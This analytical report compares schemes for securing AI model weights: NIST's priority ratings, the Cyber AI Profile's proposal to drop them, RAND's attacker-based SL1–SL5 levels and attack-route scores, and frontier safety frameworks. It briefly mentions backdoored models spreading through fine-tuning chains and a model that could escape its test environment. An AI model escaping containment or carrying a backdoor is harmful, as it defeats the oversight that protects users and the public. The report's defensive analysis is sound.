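Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could settle the question by repeating the compression and getting an identical file. They took the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and excluded two that had no weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the information needed. The test was strict, since GGUF has no field for one required item, the environment in which the publisher built the file. They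 then tried to recreate files from four of the collections. The published details were not enough to reproduce any file of the most common type they tested. When they supplied one missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part, seven of eight files were identical on one kind of processor.

The missing record is therefore quite small. Booth and colleagues do suggest considering a record of build tools' versions and features, but under PW.6.2, a task rated Low.

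### Are the lower ratings justified?

The case for rating signatures (PS.2.1) and provenance records (PS.3.2) below storage is that neither keeps an intruder out. They help people discover an attack or trace its effects, but only if somebody checks them. A developer choosing between restricting access to its weights and documenting them is usually better off restricting access first.

PW.4.4, a task rated High, depends on these Medium tasks. It includes verifying the integrity and provenance of any model that a developer acquires. Doing this properly requires a signature or hash and some record of origin, which the supplier produces through its own Medium tasks. The developer cannot schedule the supplier's work, so it can only ask for the information in a contract or choose a different model.

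Provenance records also become more valuable as models are built on other models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts over two million models and cites earlier research which found that links between language models are often implicit and poorly tracked. If a widely used model has a backdoor, models built from it may have it too, so their owners need to know which model they started from. Tuning changes the weights, so a hash can no longer link a tuned model to its original. Written descriptions can, but *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) warns that people who pass a model on can falsify them. The paper instead looks for evidence of ancestry in the weights.

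CoSAI proposes three levels of maturity for signing models. At the first level, the developer signs the model. At the second, the developer also links that signature to the signatures of the models and other components it built on. At the third, the developer adds signed statements about how it made the model. A signed statement can still be false, but the signature identifies who made it, so users can stop trusting that signer.

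The Low rating for archives (PS.3.1) is the hardest to defend. The tasks for data and weights concern unauthorised access and modification, which covers theft and tampering but not a failed disk or an employee's mistaken deletion. Apart from one mention of availability in the advice under PS.1.1, protection from accidental loss comes mainly from the archive task. Booth and colleagues may have assumed that companies keep copies anyway. An archive also gives thieves one more copy to steal, though encrypting it and keeping it offline would reduce that risk. A spare copy costs so little compared with a training run that Medium seems more reasonable.

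### The same attack on three developers

Three hypothetical companies have models of similar ability. The first keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet. The second publishes its weights. The third downloads the second company's model and tunes it on medical records so that it can summarise them for hospitals. At each company, an intruder breaks into the storage system, copies the weights and replaces them with a backdoored version.

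| | Closed weights | Published weights | Tuned from a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the copying | Large: the thief gets a model that nobody else has | None after release | Possible leak of patients' details |
| Harm from the replacement | Reaches all customers, but the company can restore its own copy | Reaches everyone who downloads the file, and the company cannot recall it | Reaches the hospitals |
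| Most useful controls | Indirect access, encryption, multi-party approval | A signature over the whole release | Checking the publisher's signature, then signing the tuned version |
| Rating to raise | None | PS.2.1 | PS.3.2 |

NIST's ratings suit the first company best. Its customers never receive the model file, so they have no use for a release signature. The company still benefits from signing the model after training and checking it before loading it onto the servers that customers use, but that comes under PS.1.3. Signing is therefore part of a High task when it protects stored weights and a Medium task when it helps outsiders check a release.

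How long the first company must protect its weights depends on whose rules it follows. Under the European Commission's code, the security commitment lasts until a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption makes sense for public safety, since a criminal could download the better model. The company might still lose sales if a rival stole the weaker one, so it has a commercial reason to keep protecting it.

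For the second company, secrecy matters until the day of release, and afterwards only for what it holds back, such as private data, reward models and unreleased versions. Encrypting the weights achieves nothing once they are published, but requiring two people to approve any change to the download page is still useful. Integrity arguably matters more for this company than for the first, because altered copies can spread to machines it does not control. It should treat PS.2.1 as High. The European code does not encourage this, because its security commitment ends at publication and its listed measures do not include signatures.

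The third company has to check integrity twice. Before tuning, it should verify the publisher's signature, or it may build on a model that already has a backdoor. Tuning changes the weights, so the old signature no longer matches, and the company, now a producer in CoSAI's terms, must sign its own version. It should also record which model it started from, because otherwise it may not realise that a flaw announced by the publisher affects its product.

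Although this company started from public weights, confidentiality matters again because the tuned model may reveal details from the medical records. NIST's advice on models trained on sensitive data therefore applies. If the company wants a compressed version, it should download the original weights, check their signature and compress them itself, since the publisher's signature doesn't cover a copy compressed by someone else.

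## Why NIST proposed to drop priorities from its newer AI profile

NIST's second AI profile also has priority ratings, but in April 2026 NIST proposed to remove them. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025 numbered NIST IR 8596, rates 106 security outcomes for any organisation that uses AI, from restaurants that forecast demand to companies that build models.

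The outcomes come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to running a security programme. Each one is a result to achieve, such as working backups, and the organisation chooses the method. The 2024 profile is narrower and covers the development of AI models and of software that contains them.

### Three areas and three ratings

Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems and their data, suppliers and machines. Defend covers using AI in an organisation's own defences, for example to sort through security alerts. Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails. Every outcome has a separate rating in each area, for a total of 318 ratings. A developer's models and training data fall mainly under Secure.

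A rating of 1 (High) marks the outcomes most critical to an area, which organisations should typically address first with the resources they have. A 2 (Moderate) marks the next priority. A 3 (Foundational) marks outcomes that are generally important but "may not require the same level of urgency". Megas and colleagues add that "Foundational" does not mean low priority and that organisations should consider every outcome.

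This scale combines importance ("critical"), urgency and place in a sequence ("the next priority after"), which were separate in the example of four security jobs. A manager who sees a 2 can't tell whether the outcome prevents less harm, can safely wait or depends on something else. The name "Foundational" adds to the confusion because it suggests work to do first, but the scale uses it for work to do last.

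The numbers also leave out difficulty, as Megas and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show which work offers the best value for money. Megas and colleagues call the rating process "a subjective exercise" that rests on observation and expert opinion. They are more open about their method than NIST was in the 2024 profile, which doesn't explain how it chose its ratings, but their description doesn't help a reader check any particular number.

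### How the draft rates data protection

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect stored data (data at rest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Protect data moving over a network (data in transit) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Protect data while a program is using it (data in use) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Make, protect and test backups | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Megas and colleagues give stored data a 1 under Secure, even though they think ordinary encryption and backups are the right protection for it. They rate it this high because a model trains badly on data that someone has altered and can't train at all on corrupted data. So a high rating doesn't mean that an outcome requires new techniques.

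Data in use does raise a new problem, because an AI system that searches by meaning is harder to restrict than a conventional database. A database query returns the records it specifies, so engineers can closely control what a user sees, whereas the AI system may reveal sensitive information in an answer. Megas and colleagues advise generally treating a model as having the same sensitivity as the data it was trained on and the data it can access while running.

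The rating of 3 for data in transit is harder to understand. Megas and colleagues list the same dangers for it as for stored data, including poisoning and leaks. Their only comment on the rating is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", but they say the same about stored data, which they rate 1. Perhaps they assumed that most organisations already encrypt their network traffic and have little left to do. A developer that moves unencrypted weights between data centres would be wrong to delay encrypting them because of the 3.

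Backups get a 2 under Secure, where the advice is to keep tested copies of validated models, clean training data and configuration files so that the organisation can recover quickly from poisoning or tampering. For a developer, this rating is more sensible than the Low that the 2024 profile gives to archiving releases. The same advice appears word for word under Defend, but with a 3. There may be a good reason for the difference, for example that a company can reinstall a defensive tool it bought, but Megas and colleagues don't give one.

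### The comments and the four options

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and took written comments until the end of that month. It received more than 1,400 comments on all parts of the document. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which participants were to read before an online working session on 28 April, sorts the feedback on priorities into five themes. People wanted different names for the ratings, another level, better definitions, an explanation of why one outcome could have different ratings in different areas, and a description of the method.

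None of those themes is a request to remove the ratings, but NIST described removal as "the most viable option" based on the feedback so far. It may have concluded that no wording would make the scale clear to everyone. But the comments seem to have come from people who wanted to use the ratings and couldn't, since some asked for another level on the scale.

NIST presented four options to the session. Its slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), include a mock-up of each option using the same outcome, which is to manage the identities and credentials (such as accounts and passwords) of users, services and hardware.

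| Option | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep three levels and define them better | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Add a fourth level for work to do first | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Rate how far AI changes the usual security work | Minimal | Significant | Substantial |
| 4. Remove the ratings and keep the advice (NIST's preference) | None | None | None |

The mock-ups may contain placeholders, but they show how easily a scale can confuse people. In the second option, the new level for work to do first seems to be numbered 4, although 1 otherwise means most critical. In the third, Thwart is labelled "Substantial", although the advice beneath it is that standard practices apply. Secure is labelled "Minimal", although its advice, to give AI systems their own traceable accounts, is specific to AI.

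The third option would also have rated how much AI changes each outcome rather than how important the outcome is. Protecting stored data would presumably score near the bottom, because AI hardly changes how to do it, even though Megas and colleagues put it among the most critical outcomes. A developer that used such a scale to set its budget would neglect ordinary security, and the 2024 profile's Low ratings can encourage the same mistake.

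Participants answered anonymous polls during the session. The slides had already marked removal as NIST's preferred option, so the votes are weak evidence of what participants would have chosen unprompted.

### NIST's reasons for removal

NIST's broadest reason is that the profile's users are too different to share one ranking. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI in different ways and under different rules, and some have much more experienced security teams than others. The draft let each organisation raise or lower any rating, but this only partly solves the problem. A team with the expertise to correct 318 ratings could probably have ranked the outcomes without them, and a team without that expertise will tend to leave the ratings unchanged.

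NIST's objection to one scale for every user of AI carries less weight for AI developers, who are a much narrower group and have many of the same assets to protect. NIST accepts that ratings can work well in a profile for a single sector. Its objection is therefore a weak argument against the 2024 profile's ratings.

Profiles can also conflict. When NIST announced the draft, it noted that it had written other profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. A bank that builds its own models might want to use two profiles at once. If they rated backups differently, or on different scales, the bank would have to decide which to follow. Another bank might decide differently, and the two would lose the common vocabulary that profiles are supposed to provide. This is a real problem, but a bank with no ratings also has to decide for itself, with less guidance.

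Ratings also go out of date quickly. NIST expects some of today's AI priorities to become normal business practice, and organisations that followed the old ratings would then spend money on work that most others had finished. For example, the 2024 profile's ratings are older than the current tools for signing models. But advice goes out of date as well, and NIST could update a table of numbers more easily than the pages of text it plans to keep.

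One reason is that a low rating can weaken a team's request for money. Suppose a security team asks for $300,000 to encrypt traffic between its company's data centres. A finance manager could reply that NIST gives data in transit a 3, the lowest rating on the scale, and the team would have to explain that "Foundational", the label for a 3, doesn't mean low. NIST worries that the profile could obstruct work that is critical for a particular organisation.

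Removing the ratings could weaken other funding requests. A team that wants money to protect stored weights can point to a priority rating of 1, and loses that support if NIST removes the ratings. Removal helps requests that the ratings undervalue and hurts those they value correctly, so the net effect depends on how often the ratings are right. NIST's essay has no evidence about how often they are right or how often managers consult such ratings.

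NIST also gives some smaller reasons for dropping priorities. Entries under Defend mix opportunities to use AI with warnings about it, so readers can't tell which a rating refers to. Priorities are also an optional part of a profile, and two of NIST's existing technology profiles, on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, have none. Those two examples show that a profile can omit ratings, but not that its users are better off without them.

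### The case for keeping them

The people who asked for a profile wanted help with choosing what to work on. In its slides for the January workshop, NIST (2026) reported hearing that security chiefs were already busy with daily operations and "could benefit from prioritization". Megas and colleagues offered their ratings to help organisations decide what to address sooner. Without the ratings, a security chief gets a long list of outcomes with advice on each and has to rank them, which the profile was partly meant to help with.

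NIST's account of the workshop supports both sides. Participants wanted practical resources, especially for smaller organisations and those already overwhelmed, which is an argument for some kind of ranking. They also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that new technology would make them useless. The later report on the event, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), similarly lists both the profile's stability over time and ideas for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes.

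These requests are compatible if the ratings are separate from the text. Participants also suggested issuing the profile as a workbook that users could filter. NIST could put dated ratings in this workbook and update them without revising the whole document. It could perhaps include one set for model developers and another for organisations that only buy AI services. This would address most of the objections about different users and ageing priorities, but NIST would have to update the ratings regularly.

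NIST replies that the remaining advice and references would be enough to inform each organisation's decisions. That depends on people reading them closely, and another proposed change would make a quick reading riskier. Commenters found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous, so NIST wants to replace it with a statement that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme. If NIST makes both changes, the entry for stored data under Secure will lose its priority of 1 and carry that statement instead. A neighbouring column will still explain why stored data matters so much, but a hurried reader could easily miss it and conclude that there was nothing to do.

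Some commenters also disputed the idea behind the phrase, arguing that standard controls cannot handle some features of language models, including weights that thieves can extract. NIST's counterexample is that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. That is right about encryption but less convincing for controls such as an interface that limits how fast weights can leave a server, which most companies have never had to build for ordinary files.

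On balance, NIST has shown that this particular scale is faulty, but not that ratings are useless. A better repair would be to rate importance alone and mark prerequisites separately, just as CISA's goals list cost, impact and ease separately. The second option came close, but it would have put both on a single scale again.

### An earlier scale for sequencing

NIST has previously used a scale with a single meaning. In Revision 4 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, the codes P1 to P3 showed only the order in which to implement the controls.

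Revision 5 has no priority codes. NIST withdrew all of Revision 4 because Revision 5 had replaced it, so the withdrawal is not evidence that Revision 4's codes had failed.

### Choosing controls by use case

Agencies can also narrow down the work by selecting controls from the same catalogue instead of ranking them. They start with one of three security baselines, depending on whether a breach of their system would do low, moderate or high harm. An overlay then adds some controls, drops others and explains how to apply the rest to a particular use.

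NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI. According to the April slides, it defines a use case, assesses the risks, chooses and adapts controls to manage them, and looks for gaps between the risks and the existing controls. For a hypothetical company that trains a language model on its own cluster, the assessment might identify theft of the weights by someone using a stolen staff account. The catalogue already has a control for least privilege, which the overlay could extend to the automated accounts that run training jobs. If no existing control limited how much data the model server could send out, that would be a gap for NIST to address.

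This approach avoids the problem of different users, because each overlay is for one use. It also gives engineers more detail than a number from 1 to 3, and auditors can use NIST's existing procedures for checking the controls. NIST expects most AI controls to resemble those for other software, so a company that already uses the catalogue would not have to start again.

The method assumes that an organisation has a security programme with a stated risk tolerance, knows the catalogue, has already put its controls in place and monitors them. Many smaller developers do not meet these assumptions. A start-up with two security engineers may meet none of them, and an overlay would be of little use to it until it did.

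An overlay also doesn't show what to do first. It separates the controls that apply from those that don't, which is a ranking with only two levels. If 80 controls apply and a company can afford 40 this year, it has the same difficulty choosing among them as a developer has with the 21 tasks rated High in the 2024 profile. Overlays could replace much of the newer profile's advice on how to protect AI systems, but they are a poor substitute for its ratings.

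### Where the two projects stand

In April 2026, NIST planned to release five publications on overlays in 2026 and early 2027: an overview and volumes on predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), generative AI, developing secure AI systems, and AI agents. The volume on secure development, NIST IR 8605C, will matter most to companies that train models. NIST has made the most progress on the predictive AI overlay and issued an annotated outline of it in January. At the start of December 2026, NIST's project page still had that outline but no draft of the overlay for developers.

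The newer profile is also behind schedule. NIST had intended to release an initial public draft, the stage after the preliminary one, during 2026. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and the latest version there was the December 2025 draft, which still contains all its ratings. Both projects have new names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Documents published earlier keep their original wording.

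After the initial public draft, NIST plans to hold a third workshop and possibly publish a second public draft before the final text. Until then, removing the ratings is still a proposal. A developer that uses the draft in the meantime should record why it accepts or changes each rating, so that its plans still make sense if NIST removes them.

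## Security levels defined by the attacker

A developer can also plan its security by deciding which attackers it needs to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that earlier sections drew on, takes this approach. It proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a developer still needs NIST's guidance on poisoned training data, tampering and accidental loss.

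### From attackers to levels

Nevo and colleagues first defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They call the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
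| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure (insiders have less money and skill, but already have access) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states and similar groups | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

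Syndicates and insiders are in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

Nevo and colleagues then listed 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories. They included a method if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. They then worked with the experts to score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5. The table below gives each class's highest score in each category.

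| Category | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting around the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
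| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In these scores, "success" means getting a step closer to the weights, and the imagined victim is an average technology company with only common protections. A 5 therefore doesn't mean that a syndicate would probably steal the weights of a well-defended developer.

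Finally, Nevo and colleagues generally placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack route the measure blocks. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against dishonest employees start at SL3. Because security measures affect one another, they then adjusted the set of measures at each level over several rounds of consultation.

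### What each level adds

A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, as well as more skilled hackers who attack at random. Much of this protection comes from using modern devices and a large cloud provider. The developer also requires two-factor authentication at login, records who opens the weights, and installs most software updates within two weeks. Nevo and colleagues advise companies at this level to rely on standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

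SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Weights may be stored on servers but never on laptops. Researchers can copy them between servers, as long as every copy has the same protection and the developer searches for copies that don't. Staff log in with hardware keys, outside specialists try to break in, and a response team is available day and night. One item in the package is to follow NIST's entire framework for secure software. Most of SL2 is familiar good practice, and the hard part is applying it everywhere. According to RAND (2024), insiders are one of the biggest risks to a developer at this level, but the SL2 package isn't designed to stop them.

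At SL3, staff can no longer make their own copies of the weights, which stay in a few central places on dedicated machines. People work through a copy-resistant interface, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer runs an insider-threat programme and monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and gives that team access to its designs and code. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

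At SL4, which is meant to defend against standard state operations, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store. Confidential computing runs the model inside protected hardware, so an intruder on the machine can't read the weights in its memory. The developer also vets investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and lets its security team refuse compromises that other departments want. These measures slow work much more than those at SL3.

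SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. Except for copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody gets unsupervised access. Protection has to match what the US government requires for top-secret material. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

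The upper levels also require independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 20% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 4% with two layers, 0.16% with four and about 0.0003% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An attacker who took over one administrator's account, or exploited one flaw in a shared operating system, might get through several layers at once.

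### The measures RAND called urgent

Nevo and colleagues generally advise developers to finish one level before paying for the next. They also list eight measures as urgent for the most advanced developers. Four are to write a security plan that covers the full range of ways to steal weights, keep all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces. The other four are to run insider-threat programmes, build several layers of defence, hire outsiders to imitate realistic attackers, and use confidential computing.

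RAND gives three reasons for the choice. The measures are critical to protecting weights, developers could put most of them in place within about a year if they made them a priority, and the leading developers had not yet fully done so. The list can't serve as a general ranking because it leaves out measures the leading developers had already fully put in place. Multifactor authentication is missing, presumably for that reason. Confidential computing was not ready for production use in mid-2024, so it fits the second reason badly, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step.

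Six of the eight measures belong to the SL3 package, although RAND already calls centralising the copies critical in its comments on SL2. The list is in effect a plan for moving from SL2 to SL3, which suggests that the leading developers had not fully reached SL3 in 2024. A developer using the list now should first check which of the measures it still lacks.

### How a package differs from a ranked list

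A developer that follows NIST's ratings can measure its progress by counting tasks. If it finishes 20 of the 21 High tasks, it has done 95% of them. Under RAND's scheme, the same developer may have gained very little, because attackers choose the route. Suppose it has an excellent interface, strict approvals and a good insider-threat programme, but a researcher has left an old copy of the weights on an ordinary server. A thief will take that copy, and independent layers of security don't help if none of them protects that server. Nevo and colleagues also warn about forgotten copies, and add that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

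Managers can also use the levels to judge spending. They can ask which additional attackers the company could stop by spending $5 million, rather than how many tasks the money would complete. This can prevent waste. For example, shielding a building against electronic eavesdropping achieves little for a company that can't stop a bribed employee, because a state able to eavesdrop in this way can also pay bribes. Each class of attacker can do everything that the weaker classes can, which is the main reason for completing the levels in order. The exception is work that takes years, which may have to start before the lower levels are finished.

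Levels hide partial progress. A company that has implemented nine tenths of SL3 is still at SL2, though it is presumably harder to steal from than before. The scheme also doesn't show which measures within a level to do first. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which contributed most. That is a problem for RAND, but it is also a reason to be cautious about any list, including NIST's, that singles out the most important tasks.

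NIST wants to drop the priorities from its newer profile because users differ too much. Nevo and colleagues accept that flexible guidance is easier to adapt, but object that it lets companies reach "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security. They consider this a problem when a theft could harm the public, though acceptable when a company risks only its own money. RAND can also be more specific than NIST because it deals with one asset at one kind of company. RAND doesn't tell developers which level to choose, however. That depends partly on how dangerous the model is and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere, and several companies have written their own policies for deciding.

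### Know-how and insight security levels

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They kept the attacker classes and the nine categories and listed 44 attack routes, six of them new. The new routes include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and learning from former employees. The group also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These are cumulative, and each builds on the corresponding level for weights.

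| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that watches important devices for intruders |
| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know sharing; encrypted laptops; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments; soundproof rooms; strict travel rules; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
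| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments; no remote work; government-style vetting; living quarters on site |

A compartment is a body of information that only a named group may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central defence for know-how, because the best defences for weights depend on a model being a very large file. An output limit can delay the theft of a large model for days, but a page of notes would pass through it in well under a second. A developer can also keep weights off laptops, but it can hardly do the same with ideas, which researchers carry in their heads.

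Controls on people therefore have to come earlier. The scheme for weights first covers insiders at SL3, but in the scheme for know-how, need-to-know sharing and exit procedures start at ISL2. Participants in the newer report's workshop considered human intelligence the most serious threat and rated human intelligence routes as highly feasible even for amateurs. In the 2024 report, every such route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2. The difference is plausible because an amateur with $1,000 is unlikely to bribe a senior researcher to copy a model, but might overhear one talking at a conference. The method may also explain part of the difference, because the newer scores began as yes-or-no votes and could show how many experts thought a route feasible rather than how likely it was to work.

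An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also breach compartments by revealing one team's secret work to another. For a developer that relies on such assistants, limiting what they can read is probably more urgent than soundproofing.

A developer can choose a different level for each asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The choice also depends on how long an idea stays valuable. Some ideas give a company an advantage for only a few weeks, so a secure building that takes years to complete makes sense only if the company expects to keep producing secrets worth protecting. The strictest compartments also interfere with research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

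### How reliable are the estimates?

The 2024 scores rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and Nevo and colleagues encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Each published score is a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. Nevo and colleagues set aside an expert's view if it contradicted known attacks, for example a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

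The experts agreed most about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking. They differed much more about states, spies and physical break-ins, so the evidence is better for SL1 and SL2 than for SL4 and SL5. The number of attack routes open only to states is also unclear. Nevo and colleagues put it at about a dozen in their summary and eight in their text, while their table shows nine.

Another weakness is that the rule for sorting measures into levels treats a score of 1 as infeasible, although a 1 can mean a nearly 20% chance of success. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but their scores describe a single operation. A famous developer that attracts thousands of amateur attackers may therefore need some measures earlier than the levels indicate.

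Nevo and colleagues defend their method by arguing that relying only on known attacks would make states look weaker than they are. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks never become public. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it also means that outsiders can't check the scores that matter most for SL4 and SL5. The packages are also not based on records of how often companies with those protections suffered thefts.

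A different mix of experts in the 2026 study might also have produced a different ISL4. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence work thought them essential against states.

### Can any level stop a determined state?

The experts in the 2024 study disagreed about this more than about anything else in the levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 package was enough to stop every attacker, and others claimed that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches, which gives the more pessimistic view some support.

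Nevo and colleagues partly concede the point by defining SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying that a system at this level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. They also say that standard products and practices can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But they think developers could eventually reach SL5 with better hardware, isolated networks and government help, and they say they avoided measures that would need new scientific research.

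Even if the pessimists are right, their claim is an argument against SL5, not SL4. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority operations at OC5. A developer that could stop OC4 operations would force a state to use one of its few OC5 operations on the theft. The optimists' claim is a stronger reason to hesitate over SL4, because it would mean that most of the extra spending achieved nothing. RAND has no data that could settle the dispute.

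For most of their analysis, Nevo and colleagues assume the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but they warn that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### Attackers who use AI

The attacker classes depend on how much skilled labour an attacker has, and AI agents can now supply some of it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute had commissioned an earlier study, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), of how much AI helped people below expert level. Sperisen and colleagues report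 that participants generally struggled even with AI, and that the study found no statistically significant benefit. The results changed when researchers tested agents that do the work themselves instead of assistants that advise a person.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS, takes a more restrained view and argues that AI mainly adds speed, volume and noise to what attackers were already doing. Speed alone is a serious problem for the lower levels. CSIS reports that attackers now start scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes. SL1 allows two weeks for most updates, and SL2 allows seven days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems. Those deadlines look too long for any machine reachable from the internet.

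Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cheaper attacks will bring smaller organisations within range of sophisticated operations, while larger ones will face attackers who can probe more of their systems. It also predicts that security teams will receive more alerts than people can sort through. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, so this paper is the nearest thing to a reply from one of the report's authors. It suggests that a small developer can no longer choose SL2 just because serious attackers have ignored it so far.

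Attackers are also becoming harder to classify. Anthropic reports giving its highest risk score to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The software they had built around an AI agent set them apart, because it let the agent link the stages of an attack by itself.

RAND's definitions need less revision than its scores as AI makes attackers more capable. Nevo and colleagues define each class by what an operation can do, and treat labels such as "amateur" only as examples. If a beginner with AI agents can do the work of ten experienced professionals, the operation belongs in OC3, and SL3 is still the level meant to stop it. But the 2024 scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low now. Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering (tricking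 staff into helping), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. Since a score above 1 moves a measure to a lower level, updating the table would probably move some SL3 measures into SL1 or SL2.

The upper levels should change less. Of the nine routes in the table that only states can use, six involve physical access or human intelligence, such as an armed break-in or placing a spy among job applicants. AI can help plan these operations, but it doesn't give an amateur a team of burglars or a government's legal protection.

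## How AI companies tie security to model capability

RAND leaves each developer to choose its own security level, and several companies base that choice on what their models can do. Thieves could do far more harm with a model that helps to design a biological weapon than with one that only summarises documents. The companies set out their rules in policies often called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

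### From a test result to a security standard

A company first defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model, sometimes during training, and senior staff review the results. If they decide that the model has reached the threshold, or that they can no longer rule that out, the company delays its release, or even further training, until the model meets a stated security standard.

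OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it covers. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage without being released if someone stole it or it escaped its test environment.

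In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights.

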